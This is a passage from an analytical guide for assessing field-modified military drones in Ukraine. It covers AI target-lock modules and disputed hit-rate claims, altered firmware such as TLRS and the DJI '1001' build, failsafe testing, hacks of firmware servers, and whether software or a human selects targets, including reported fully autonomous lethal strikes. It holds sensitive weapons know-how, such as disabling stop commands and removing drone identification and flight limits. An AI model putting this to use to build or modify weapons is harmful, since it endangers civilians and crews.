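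Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that software also sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. Combat experience therefore supports the general concern about wrong locks, although drift itself is known mainly from research.

Volkov also reported that guidance often fails in forests because trees confuse the software. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of cameras and guidance software, explains a likely cause in *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*. Basic tracking uses contrast or matches a stored picture, and it fails when something covers the target or the viewing angle changes. The company is describing modules that cost $100 or less while promoting a more expensive product, but its explanation is consistent with Volkov's experience with trees.

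The assessor also needs to know what the drone does if its attack fails. It might continue on its last heading, circle, or hand control back to a pilot who may no longer have a signal. Teledyne FLIR advertises software that lets a drone break off and attack again, whereas simpler systems keep diving until they hit something or lose the target. A Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a gust near the ground can carry the drone off course, and that the algorithm cannot start a second pass by itself.

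**The drone's images can differ from the test images.** Ukrainian developers often train their software on pictures from a particular sector of the front and a particular type of drone. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, explained why in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. A reconnaissance drone films a vehicle from higher up and further away than an FPV drone does, so its pictures may be unsuitable for training an FPV drone's software. The type of camera also matters, so a workshop that replaces the camera may weaken the guidance without touching the module.

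The same problem can appear when a unit moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says such software may need retraining before it works in new or complex surroundings. One drone manufacturer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that ordinary FPV cameras were too poor to recognise targets at 500 metres, about where TFL-1 is supposed to take over. Camouflage makes recognition harder still. Igor Raikov, a platoon commander in the Khartia Brigade, said the Russians hide so well that only a person can identify the target and place the lock. Front-line users have documented these recognition failures fairly well, but their reports rarely separate the camera's effect from the software's. Test flights should use the unit's own camera, over the terrain where it will fight and in the poorest light in which its pilots expect to use the lock.

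**The module may be poorly matched to the flight controller.** The drone can then miss even if the software tracks the right object perfectly. The module's steering commands are designed for a drone that responds at a certain rate. With a heavier charge or different flight settings, the drone may turn too late, overshoot and swing from side to side. Delay makes this worse because a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour travels more than two metres, roughly the width of a car, in a tenth of a second.

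The combat evidence for a mismatch between the two devices is indirect. Bison's gusts and the badly configured kits of 2024 show that wind and poor settings cause misses. A pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that his unit's guidance coped poorly with vehicles driving over uneven ground. Any of these problems could involve a mismatch, but nobody has publicly traced them to one.

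### The claim of two to four times more hits

Azhnyuk says that TFL-1 has made drone strikes two to four times more effective while raising the cost by only 10 percent. This seems to conflict with what technicians told Chivers, that such drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

Part of the conflict between the vendor's claim and the technicians' view comes from differences in pilots' starting accuracy. If ordinary crews hit with 15 of every 100 drones, a two- to fourfold improvement means 30 to 60 hits. A skilled pilot with a clear signal who already hits with 60 of 100 cannot double that. The vendor's claim can therefore hold only where hit rates were low to begin with. The technicians, however, had skilled pilots in mind. Mex said that without guidance he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and the average accuracy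 of expert pilots is not relevant to a shot like that.

The size of the improvement also depends on which flights the vendor counts. A Ukrainian operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that under heavy jamming a drone may never get close enough to use its guidance. Suppose a crew with guidance and a crew without it launch 100 drones each, and each loses 50 to jamming before they get near a target. The crew without guidance hits with 20 of its remaining 50. The crew with guidance locks on with all 50 and hits with 40. Guidance has doubled the hits per launch, from 20 to 40 percent, but someone who compares the guided crew's hits per lock (80 percent) with the other crew's hits per launch (20 percent) will report a fourfold improvement. The Fourth Law has not published the calculation behind its claim. Ukraine's Arms Monitor also gives a combat hit rate of about 80 percent for the Lupynis-10,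 without saying whether it is per launch or per lock.

Azhnyuk's claim is also weak evidence about the factory-equipped Vyriy-10, because he based it on modules already with the brigades when the factory version was only entering mass production. Crews earn extra points for confirmed strikes with these drones and can exchange the points for equipment. This gives them a reason to report doubtful hits, and Defence Matters notes that the criteria for confirming a hit are not fully public. Early results from two units differed widely, with ten hits in ten launches for one and hits in about half of twenty launches for the other. CSIS's estimate of a three- to fourfold improvement offers only partial support, because it draws on interviews with manufacturers as well as officers.

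The sceptical accounts are also limited, because most date from 2025 or earlier and the technology has spread rapidly since. Breaking Defense reported that CSIS could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that such guidance was in widespread use by July 2026. Fixed-wing drones with AI targeting had been striking Russian supply convoys since the spring, so the old complaint about moving vehicles may no longer apply to the newest systems. But wide use is weak evidence of accuracy, because a unit that loses most of its drones to jamming will accept a module that hits half the time, even if an expert pilot with a clear signal would do better.

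The most useful comparison for a particular drone is between the same crews flying with and without the module, against similar targets and under similar jamming. It should count every launch, including those where the drone never reached the point of locking on, and list strikes on the wrong object separately.

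## Assessing replaced firmware

Replaced firmware leaves no visible trace, unlike a guidance module, which adds a box, a cable and often a camera that an inspector can find. Even a careful inspection of the parts therefore reveals little about how a drone will behave. Two drones may look identical, yet one may fall when it loses its signal while the other flies on. ArmyInform reports that even Ukrainian and Russian FPV drones often have similar hardware and differ mainly in their software and radio frequencies.

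### Why new firmware can spoil a drone's handling

The Korsar technician's warning about different firmware concerns a drone's "PID settings", which belong to the formula that the flight controller uses to keep the drone steady. The controller compares how fast the drone is turning with how fast the pilot wants it to turn, and it corrects the difference, or error:

correction = P × (present error) + I × (accumulated error) + D × (rate of change of the error)

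The P term responds to the current error. The I term corrects for a lasting push, such as a side wind, and the D term damps the correction so the drone doesn't overshoot. Someone has to set all three to suit the drone's weight, motors and propellers.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a drone corrects its rotation using only the P term. If it turns 10 degrees per second too fast and each correction removes 80 percent of the error, the error drops to 2, then to 0.4, and the drone steadies. If new firmware gives the same stored number 2.75 times the effect, each correction removes 220 percent of the error. The error then goes from 10 to −12 to 14.4, and the drone shakes harder with every correction, even though its physical parts have not changed.

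A pilot will notice bad handling within a minute of take-off, but changes that matter only in rare situations, such as a lost signal, can go unnoticed through dozens of successful flights.

### Betaflight, ExpressLRS and their Russian versions

Most drones on both sides rely on open-source software, which anyone can read and alter, according to a Swedish master sergeant writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Betaflight runs the flight controller, and ExpressLRS runs the radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone.

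Both programs come from hobby drone flying. An ExpressLRS pilot gives the hand controller and the drone the same "binding phrase", which determines how the link hops between frequencies. ExpressLRS's *FAQ* explains that the phrase prevents accidental collisions with other pilots and is not a security measure. That protection is enough at a flying club, but Ukrainian electronic-warfare operators forge control signals. They can stop a Russian drone's motors in mid-air or turn the drone upside down so that it crashes.

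A Russian group that began by collecting donations for army units responded by altering ExpressLRS. In August 2024 it named its version TLRS, reportedly short for "Totalitarian LRS", and released the tenth version almost a year later. The group says it has since stopped developing TLRS, but copies probably still circulate on the messaging app Telegram. The group still develops TBF, an altered version of Betaflight, and released version 7.7 on 16 December 2025.

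*Domestic software for FPV drones created by Russian military* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that the developers were finishing TBF 8 by April 2026. They had also written a configurator, a program for changing a drone's settings, with a Russian unit called Hugin. They said it would work on almost any drone with any firmware version, and they planned to offer it as a free download and in closed army groups. A crew with such a tool can change a drone again after the workshop has tested it, so a reviewer should also ask who has had access to the drone since the last test.

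The group updated its software every month, and sometimes every two weeks. It knew which version still worked best in each area, which suggests that pilots at the front were reporting back regularly. The master sergeant counts at least 25 builds, excluding Ukrainian ones, and says developers updated around four of them regularly during 2025. By this account, whether a build stays in use depends on how it performs at the front.

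Combat use is a demanding test of firmware, but mainly of the qualities that pilots can see. A pilot knows at once whether a drone got through the jamming. Developers may never hear of a fault that injures someone once in a thousand launches, or may mistake it for carelessness by the crew. A firmware build's popularity is therefore better evidence that it resists jamming than that it is safe to handle.

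Neighbouring units may also have good reason to run different versions, since an old one can outperform the latest in a particular sector. An ExpressLRS hand controller and drone need the same major version to connect. If the altered builds keep this rule, a crew that moves its hand controller to a new major version must also update every drone it wants to fly, perhaps on the night before a mission.

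### The failsafe that injured people

According to Betaflight's official guide, when an unaltered drone loses its signal, the flight controller by default holds the last commands it received for 0.3 seconds. It then centres the controls and lets the motors idle. If the signal is still missing 1.5 seconds after the last valid data, it stops the motors and the drone drops.

The previous official release waited only one second. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 22 metres in one second and 33 metres in one and a half, so even a routine update can change where the drone comes down.

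Betaflight's failsafe stops the motors by default to protect people on the ground. Betaflight also offers a mode in which the drone descends under power, but the guide advises against it because the drone can drift with the wind and land on someone with its motors running. But for an attack drone, the default means that a short burst of jamming can end the mission. The TLRS developers therefore lengthened the delay before the failsafe acts. They also disabled the command that stops the motors in flight, so that Ukrainian operators could no longer bring the drone down by forging that command.

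This also disabled the pilot's own stop command, so the crew could not switch off a drone's motors once it was armed. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences reports that this led to some injuries, without saying how many people were hurt or how. The launch crew seems most at risk, because they stand closest to an armed drone. If it tips over on take-off, its propellers keep turning beside an explosive charge, and nobody can stop them from a distance.

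The modification did what its developers intended, but it also removed a protection. TLRS might well have passed a test of its purpose, which would send the drone a forged stop command and check that it kept flying. To find the danger, someone had to test an old function by tipping an unarmed drone over on the ground and trying to switch it off. This is regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that everything that used to work still does. A reviewer of replaced firmware should list the protections in the original and test each one in the replacement, including those the new developer never mentions.

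A commander might still accept losing the stop command to get more drones through jamming, provided that the crew knows about it and arms its drones from further away. A crew that doesn't know will keep using its old launch drill.

People further away face a different risk, because a drone that has lost its signal now flies further under power before it comes down.

Later changes also need checking. TBF 7.7 reportedly warns the pilot when the drone receives a stop command, which is a sign that Ukrainian electronic warfare is active nearby. This warning doesn't establish that the pilot's own stop command works again. Russian builds now also have "suicide" functions, which presumably make lost drones destroy themselves. They also let crews hide on-screen information that could reveal the launch point, in which case an investigator who later obtains the video may be unable to tell where the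 drone came from.

Other firmware allows more outcomes. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a guide to another open-source program, explains that a user can set a drone to do nothing, land at once or fly back if it loses its signal. A drone on an automatic mission can also ignore the loss and continue. Russian programmers have also altered iNAV, a program popular for flights along a planned route. A reviewer who knows only the type of airframe cannot predict how a drone will respond to losing its signal.

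### 1001 and DJI's consumer drones

DJI, a Chinese company, keeps its drones' firmware closed. In ASIS International's *Flight Path Compromised*, the security researcher Gabriel Gonzalez says that DJI encrypts and signs the firmware. A signature lets a device check that a file comes from the manufacturer. Both armies nevertheless fly altered DJI drones, including the Mavic 3, a small consumer quadcopter.

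The best-known Russian firmware alteration is 1001. A volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, presented the first version a few weeks after opening a Telegram channel in July 2023. Oleg Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* reports that 1001 stops the drone from broadcasting the identification signal that detection systems such as AeroScope pick up. It also lets the drone enter no-fly zones, exceed DJI's limits on height and distance, and fly without GPS, so that false satellite signals cannot mislead it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that 1001 allows high-capacity batteries, which may require new flight tests.

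A reviewer cannot reliably tell that a drone is running the 1001 firmware just because a flight limit is missing. According to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, DJI's drones used to refuse to take off in restricted zones around places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants, and they braked and hovered if they reached the edge of one. DJI has since stopped blocking such flights itself, so a Mavic that takes off beside an airport may be running recent official firmware.

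By July 2025 the volunteers had reached version 53. If they numbered the versions in order, they had issued one about every two weeks, roughly as often as the TLRS group at its fastest.

In August 2024 the volunteers claimed to have modified more than 90,000 drones to run 1001, and on 16 August they put the figure at 100,000. Their claim rose to 200,000 on 2 March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May. DroneXL reports that Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows Russian military technology, doubted the August 2024 figure, and that nobody can check it independently.

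Shakirov considers the numbers plausible. The total rose from 100,000 to 200,000 in 198 days, or about 505 drones a day. The volunteers claimed more than 400 service centres, so each centre would have handled one or two drones a day, an easy workload. But this calculation relies on the volunteers' own count of centres and shows only that they could have done the work. At that rate, Russia would also need more than 180,000 Mavics a year. If the group counts installations instead of drones, a Mavic that received three updates appears three times in the total.

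DJI drones are clearly common in Russian units, but the share that runs the 1001 firmware is unknown. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025), an investigation of Russian drone attacks on civilians in the city of Kherson, identified DJI drones in 27 attacks. The identifications relied on features such as the screen layout in videos posted online, which can reveal the maker without revealing the firmware.

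DJI (2022) stated that it does not sell its products for military use, refuses to enable modifications for such use, and provides no after-sales service for drones it knows to be in military hands. It suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine on 26 April 2022. A spokesman said the aim was to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat (Gordon, 2022).

In April 2025 DJI told Human Rights Watch that the suspension was still in force and that it had removed its flight-control apps for consumer drones from the App Store in both countries. Its terms of use forbid customers to modify the product. DJI also said it cannot monitor its drones or disable them remotely, so it has little power over a Mavic after someone has modified it.

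A reviewer cannot count on DJI for help with a drone that runs the 1001 firmware. The volunteers who made it know what they changed, but they do not have DJI's responsibility for the product, and DJI has no reason to test their version.

Security faults make this gap more serious. NVD's *CVE-2026-78306*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the Mavic 3 and 15 other DJI models that can disrupt the pilot's control, video and flight data in mid-air. The remedy is a firmware update from DJI. The volunteers say they regularly adapt 1001 to new official versions, so a modified drone may eventually get the fix, but only after they add it to 1001 and the unit installs the new version. A reviewer should therefore ask which official version a copy of 1001 is based on.

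DJI published more reassuring evidence in 2026. In tests it commissioned from OnDefend, an American security company, every attempt to modify the firmware of two models' controllers failed, according to Drones Magazin's *DJI Releases Findings of the Most Comprehensive Independent Security Assessment*. OnDefend obtained the devices without warning DJI, which makes the result more credible. But the models were the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, not the Mavic 3, and the work covered a single period of about six months. OnDefend recommended continued testing of firmware and updates. The result doesn't help a reviewer whose drone already runs altered software.

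### Attacks on the firmware distributors

The volunteers do not offer 1001 for download. A soldier takes the drone to a service centre, where a technician installs the firmware from a special laptop, or "terminal", that receives updates from the group's servers. Some centres are in Russian regions, but the volunteers say most are in the war zone. Shakirov thinks the group chose this arrangement to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainian forces, although copies have occasionally leaked.

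The network also helps show where a copy of the software came from. A drone modified at a known centre on a known date probably received the volunteers' genuine software, whereas anyone can rename or alter a file passed around on Telegram. But the terminals all depend on the same servers.

In July 2025 attackers broke into those servers, put false messages on the terminals' screens and shut the servers down. The volunteers told the service centres to disconnect their terminals until further notice, as The Record and Shakirov both report. This halted new installations and updates, but drones that already had the firmware could still fly. By the volunteers' figures, each day of interruption meant 500 to 560 fewer modified drones. Units could still use other modified firmware. Nobody had claimed responsibility when the two reports were published.

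The volunteers first called the risk that the attackers had planted malicious code "extremely low". They later said they had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. This is encouraging, but the group was checking its own work, and it could have missed altered firmware installed earlier if the attackers got in more than a week before the attack. A cautious unit would have set aside drones modified shortly before the attack until someone outside the group had examined a sample.

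COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, makes altered firmware for drone controllers and monitors. When attackers struck its servers in February 2024, users could not update their controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence service and a volunteer group called the IT Army of Ukraine both claimed responsibility. Shakirov believes the attackers overloaded the servers with traffic and perhaps used other methods too.

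Ukrainian military intelligence described much greater damage. Kyiv Post relayed its claims that friend-or-foe identification servers had failed, that Russian forces had lost access to their drones, and that crews could no longer stream video to command posts. It also reported that flying with the remote controls was probably impossible. Flooding a server with traffic does not by itself change software already on a controller, so effects this broad would require the equipment to check in with the server before each use. Shakirov mentions no such requirement. The loss of updates is therefore better supported than the claim that drones became unusable, which comes from a service with an obvious interest in making its operation look successful.

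The attacks show how the operator of an update channel can become a point of failure for every unit that relies on it. If the channel goes down, units cannot respond to new jamming. An attacker who inserted malicious code could do more harm. At 500 installations a day, a change that went unnoticed for a week would reach 3,500 drones, which could all fail in the same way at once.

An honest mistake can spread by the same route. The TLRS injuries happened after the developers, not an intruder, removed the pilot's ability to stop the motors and distributed that version to the people who trusted them.

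### Questions for the assessor

Whoever builds a drone's firmware also sets the version number it reports, so an altered copy can carry an official version number. To establish which version is installed and who made it, a reviewer should ask for the installation file and trace it to a named group, service centre or workshop, separately for the flight controller and the radio receiver. For open-source firmware, the most reliable solution is often to reinstall a file of known origin and test the drone again.

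To check that a firmware file is authentic, a technician can calculate its checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the developer's. The technician should get the developer's checksum by a separate route, because an intruder who controls the server can replace both the file and the checksum published beside it. A match proves only that the developer issued the file, and an authentic copy of TLRS could still injure the crew.

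The first test checks what happens when the control signal is lost, and should be done on a bench with the propellers and explosive charge removed. The tester runs the motors, cuts the signal and times how long they keep turning. The tester then restores the signal, runs the motors again and checks that the pilot's stop command works.

A bench test of the failsafe can mislead if the tester leaves the throttle down. Betaflight has a separate function that stops the motors immediately if the throttle has been low for the ten seconds before the failsafe takes over. The tester will see the drone switch off promptly and may conclude that the failsafe works, without having tested what happens in flight. The guide therefore advises testers to raise the throttle first.

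The receiver's firmware also needs checking, because new firmware could change how the drone responds to a lost signal even if Betaflight is unchanged. When the signal is lost, some receivers can send the flight controller commands that look normal, so the flight controller doesn't detect the loss and its own failsafe never activates.

With open-source firmware, a workshop can normally reverse the change by reinstalling the official version, but it also needs a saved copy of the drone's tuning, or the handling may still be poor. According to Shakirov, the 1001 firmware for Mavic drones cannot be removed once installed. A reviewer who wants to compare the drone's behaviour before and after must therefore test it before installation or find an unmodified Mavic of the same model. If the modified drone proves unsafe, the unit can wait for a corrected version of 1001, restrict how it uses the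 drone or take it out of service.

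## Deciding whether the machine now chooses the target

New firmware can change where a drone falls, and new software on its guidance computer can change whether a person or the machine chooses the target. The American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who makes that choice. Descriptions of a drone don't reliably show who chooses. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) calls the Lupynis-10 an autonomous drone, although its maker says that humans select the target.

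### Three questions about an attack

A reviewer can classify most weapons by asking three questions about a single attack:

1. Who picks the object, a person or the software?
2. At what moment does that choice happen?
3. Can a human still cancel the attack afterwards?

"The object" means the particular truck, building or person that the weapon attacks. A pilot who sends a drone to a road has not yet chosen a truck on it. A useful test in doubtful cases is to ask what would determine which of two similar trucks, side by side, the drone hits. The pilot chooses if it depends on where the pilot places the cursor, but the software chooses if the drone attacks whichever truck the software recognises first.

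The time at which the target is chosen matters because the scene keeps changing afterwards. A petrol station that was empty when it was chosen may be full of customers when the drone arrives 15 minutes later.

A cancel button on the controller doesn't settle the third question, because the pilot also needs a working link, a picture and enough time to use it. Being able to cancel doesn't change a weapon's class under the US directive, but it reduces the danger, so the reviewer should record it separately.

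### Four cases

NPR watched a test team from The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis-10, fly a drone outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving, waited for the red flash that confirms a lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. In this system, a person chooses the target in the last part of the flight and can cancel while the radio link holds.

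This case is less clear if the software can move the lock. The system that the Ukrainian pilot Mex described to Reuters seems to shift a roughly placed mark onto the nearest car. Software that searches again after losing its target raises the same problem. If a pilot marks a truck, and the drone loses it behind a barn and then locks onto a different truck on the far side, the software has chosen the second truck.

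**Software that suggests targets for approval.** Target recognition software compares the camera image with the types of object it has been trained to recognise, and marks likely matches on the screen. In Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026), a report for Radio Svoboda on how Ukraine's forces use AI, one user says that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that a person may not see, and marks it with a small square. The person still chooses the target, but perhaps only from the objects the software has marked.

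The operator's approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the operator rejects wrong suggestions. Suppose an area contains 10 military and 100 civilian vehicles. Software that recognises 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 8 percent of the civilian ones will suggest 9 military and 8 civilian vehicles as targets. Nearly half of its suggestions are wrong, even though both error rates sound low. An attentive operator who rejects six of the eight wrong suggestions leaves two civilian vehicles in danger, compared with eight if the operator approves everything.

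Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that operators reject the AI's proposed targets often enough. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. He may be right about many systems, but a reviewer can check whether this is true of a particular one. If the software often makes mistakes in trials and the crew's records show almost no rejections, the reviewer should treat the software as choosing the target.

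The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that it had trained software to find, identify and hit a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, with no pilot at the controls. A person chooses the type of object and the place to look, probably before launch, and the software finds the individual tank.

Whether such a weapon is autonomous depends on how precisely a person chose the target. If a site has one tank and a planner selected it from satellite pictures, the software arguably only recognises a target that a human had already picked. The weapon is harder to classify if the site has twenty tanks, because the US definition of semi-autonomous weapons also covers specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. One refinery's tanks might count as such a group, but "any oil tank" would not. A reviewer should therefore ask what the drone does when the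 expected object is missing. If it attacks a similar tank at the neighbouring site instead, the software is choosing targets.

When software searches an area and attacks what it recognises, a person sets the boundaries and perhaps the types of target, but the software chooses each target. In the example above, all eight wrongly flagged civilian vehicles would be in danger because nobody would be there to reject them. The same software would put no civilian vehicles at risk in an area that contained none. The safety of an area search therefore depends heavily on how well the commander knows who is there and how long that knowledge stays accurate.

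| Case | Who picks the object? | When? | Can a human cancel? | Likely US class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on a marked vehicle | The pilot | Seconds to a minute or two before impact | While the link holds | Semi-autonomous |
| Suggested targets | The operator, if the approval is a real check | On approval | While the link holds | Semi-autonomous |
| Preset type of fixed object | A person picks the type and place, the software the individual object | Partly before launch, partly on approach | Often not | Depends on how precisely the person chose |
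| Area search | The software | During the search | Only if the drone keeps a link | Autonomous |

### How an update moves a weapon into another case

The Lupynis-10 carries a small computer whose neural network recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that this kind of technology can let a drone navigate, fly towards a target or choose a target by itself. The head of his test team said that humans select the targets. These statements can both be true, because a drone that uses recognition only to stay locked on a target may already have much of what it needs to search for targets, and the pilot's role depends on what the rest of the software allows.

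A hypothetical drone starts with an ordinary target lock. An update then adds squares around the vehicles in the picture, so the pilot approves suggestions instead of placing a mark, though the drone looks the same from the outside. The update also adds a setting that determines whether the drone breaks off or attacks the object it rates highest if the link fails while a suggestion is waiting for an answer. While the link works, the pilot answers every suggestion, so the drone behaves the same under either setting. Under jamming, a drone set to attack becomes an area-search weapon, so a reviewer who watches it only on a test range without jamming will misclassify it.

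A longer list of target types can have a similar effect. Software that looks for oil tanks at one site becomes a quite different system if someone adds trucks and widens the search area. Chivers noted in The New York Times that developers could train such software to hunt almost anything, from a parked aircraft to a bus. He also warned that many Ukrainian systems with a human override are cheap enough for capable coders anywhere to copy and modify.

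Armed forces are poorly prepared to notice these changes. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), they write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it, but never planned for a software update that greatly expands its abilities a week later. The answers to the three questions therefore apply only to one software version with one set of settings, and the reviewer has to ask them again after an update.

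The drone's hardware provides some evidence of whether its software chooses the target. If the drone has no antenna for a control link and no cable, nobody can cancel its attack. But it might be flying to fixed coordinates, in which case the software does not choose the target. A powerful onboard computer might only help with navigation.

The software that picks the target may also run outside the drone. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover command software that assigns targets and directs drones to them. If a unit connects its drones to such a system, an inspector who examines only the drones could miss the change.

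### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for weapons that automate separate steps of an attack. By the end of 2025, Chivers had seen or documented drones in which software controlled take-off, hovering, navigation, target recognition, pursuit or the final strike, but he knew of none that combined them all. These products have since become easier to obtain. In August 2026 the state-run Brave1 Market offered soldiers 46 drone products that use AI, including target recognition modules, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). Ukraine's Defence Ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI.

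More recent reports from the front are harder to classify. The headline of Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's report quotes "found it, hit it, without an operator now", which could describe an area search or a drone that finishes an attack alone after a pilot has approved the target. The remark about the little square better fits a drone that suggests targets. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator.

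#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In the best-documented case of software choosing what to attack, a Russian Molniya, a cheap one-way attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to that station and that on the final approach the software was supposed to pick the object to hit, apparently a propane tank. This matches the preset-object case.

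Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone was one of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

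The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could cancel the attack, but only the code shows that the software picked the object. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials' account of that code, and they have a stake in the story. The reporters photographed modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Even so, several kinds of evidence support the same account, which makes this a much stronger case than one person's testimony.

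According to The Insider, the drone failed to steer around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook civilians for a target. A reviewer should therefore not treat good recognition results as proof that such a weapon is safe. It is unclear whether a factory or a front-line unit fitted the computer, so the strike may not involve a field modification.

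*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS made the narrower claim that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Neither statement rules out earlier deaths caused by Ukrainian drones.

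The Molniya also shows that drones of the same type can belong to different cases, so a model name is weak evidence of whether the machine chooses the target. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* describes a Molniya that hit a moving car so precisely that a pilot was probably steering it in real time.

#### Russia's V2U

CSIS calls the V2U, another Russian attack drone, fully autonomous. CSIS also writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia "has come closest" with this drone, but later in the same paper it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

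The two statements may rest on different standards. For CSIS, genuine autonomy means a drone receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. The US definition covers only selecting and attacking the target. A V2U that follows a route someone else planned would fail the CSIS standard but could still be an autonomous weapon under the directive. Chivers's finding that no known drone automated every step of a mission also rests on a stricter standard than the directive's, so neither finding proves that there were no autonomous weapons in the war.

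CSIS does not describe a particular V2U attack or give evidence of how the drone picked a target. Its assessment is a reason to examine any captured V2U closely, but it is weaker evidence than the Zaporizhzhia wreckage about what happened in a specific strike.

#### The Chasiv Yar claim

The most far-reaching claim concerns Ukraine and first appeared in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator mode" flew without any link to their operators, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked what they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said.

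If his account is right, this was an area search that no one could cancel, and it predated the Zaporizhzhia strike by about two years.

Kokhanovskyy is a senior figure in his industry and gave specific details, but there was no video from the drones. Crews later flew other drones to the area and found, in his words, that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. On an active front, other weapons could have caused some of that damage. He also has a commercial interest in autonomy. Small Wars Journal reports that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and in August UNITED24 Media described his statements as the only evidence that drones working this way had killed soldiers.

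The claim is plausible, because by 2024 small drones could recognise a truck and fly into it, but it rests on one developer's word. The mission files, the software version, the follow-up video or a second witness from the unit could still provide better evidence.

Even if the test took place, it shows little about how well such drones work. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and nobody has said what the others did. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown humans to be better for military effectiveness, but that is a guess. Secrecy or the ministry's rules would explain the lack of reported wider use by Ukraine just as well as poor performance would.

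The evidence that Ukraine is at least testing such weapons is firmer. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Fedorov's statement carries more weight than a developer's because he had run the ministry, but he did not describe an attack that outsiders could check.

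### Ground robots that steer themselves

A machine can do a lot by itself without choosing a target. In late August 2026, Ukraine's 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade used TerMIT ground robots with a navigation module called AI KIT on a combat mission whose route took 17 hours. *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (Militarnyi, 2026) relays an account of the mission from the manufacturer, TENCORE, which called it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground platforms.

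AI KIT searches for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles and assesses whether the robot can get through. It estimates the size and nature of an obstacle without identifying it exactly, and uses a thermal camera at night. If the way is blocked, the robot follows a preset procedure. TENCORE is still working on movement without operator input, communications or GPS, so even the robot's driving is not yet fully independent.

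The first of the three questions is simple to answer here because the module doesn't attack anything, so nobody chooses a target. Ukrainian troops use TerMITs to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. The robot can still hurt someone, for example if it mistakes a person lying on the track for a bump it can drive over, and a reviewer could test that with a dummy. That is a driving safety risk, and the mission is not evidence that ground robots now choose whom to attack.

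But the TerMIT also comes in a version that carries a weapon. If a unit put AI KIT on an armed robot, the reviewer would have to separately ask the three questions about the gun. The robot might drive itself while a soldier aims and fires, or the gun might have its own recognition software.

### Ukraine's rules on human control

Ukraine's official position is that a human must stay involved in decisions to attack. According to UNITED24 Media, the Defence Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine does not officially field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and that it has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force.

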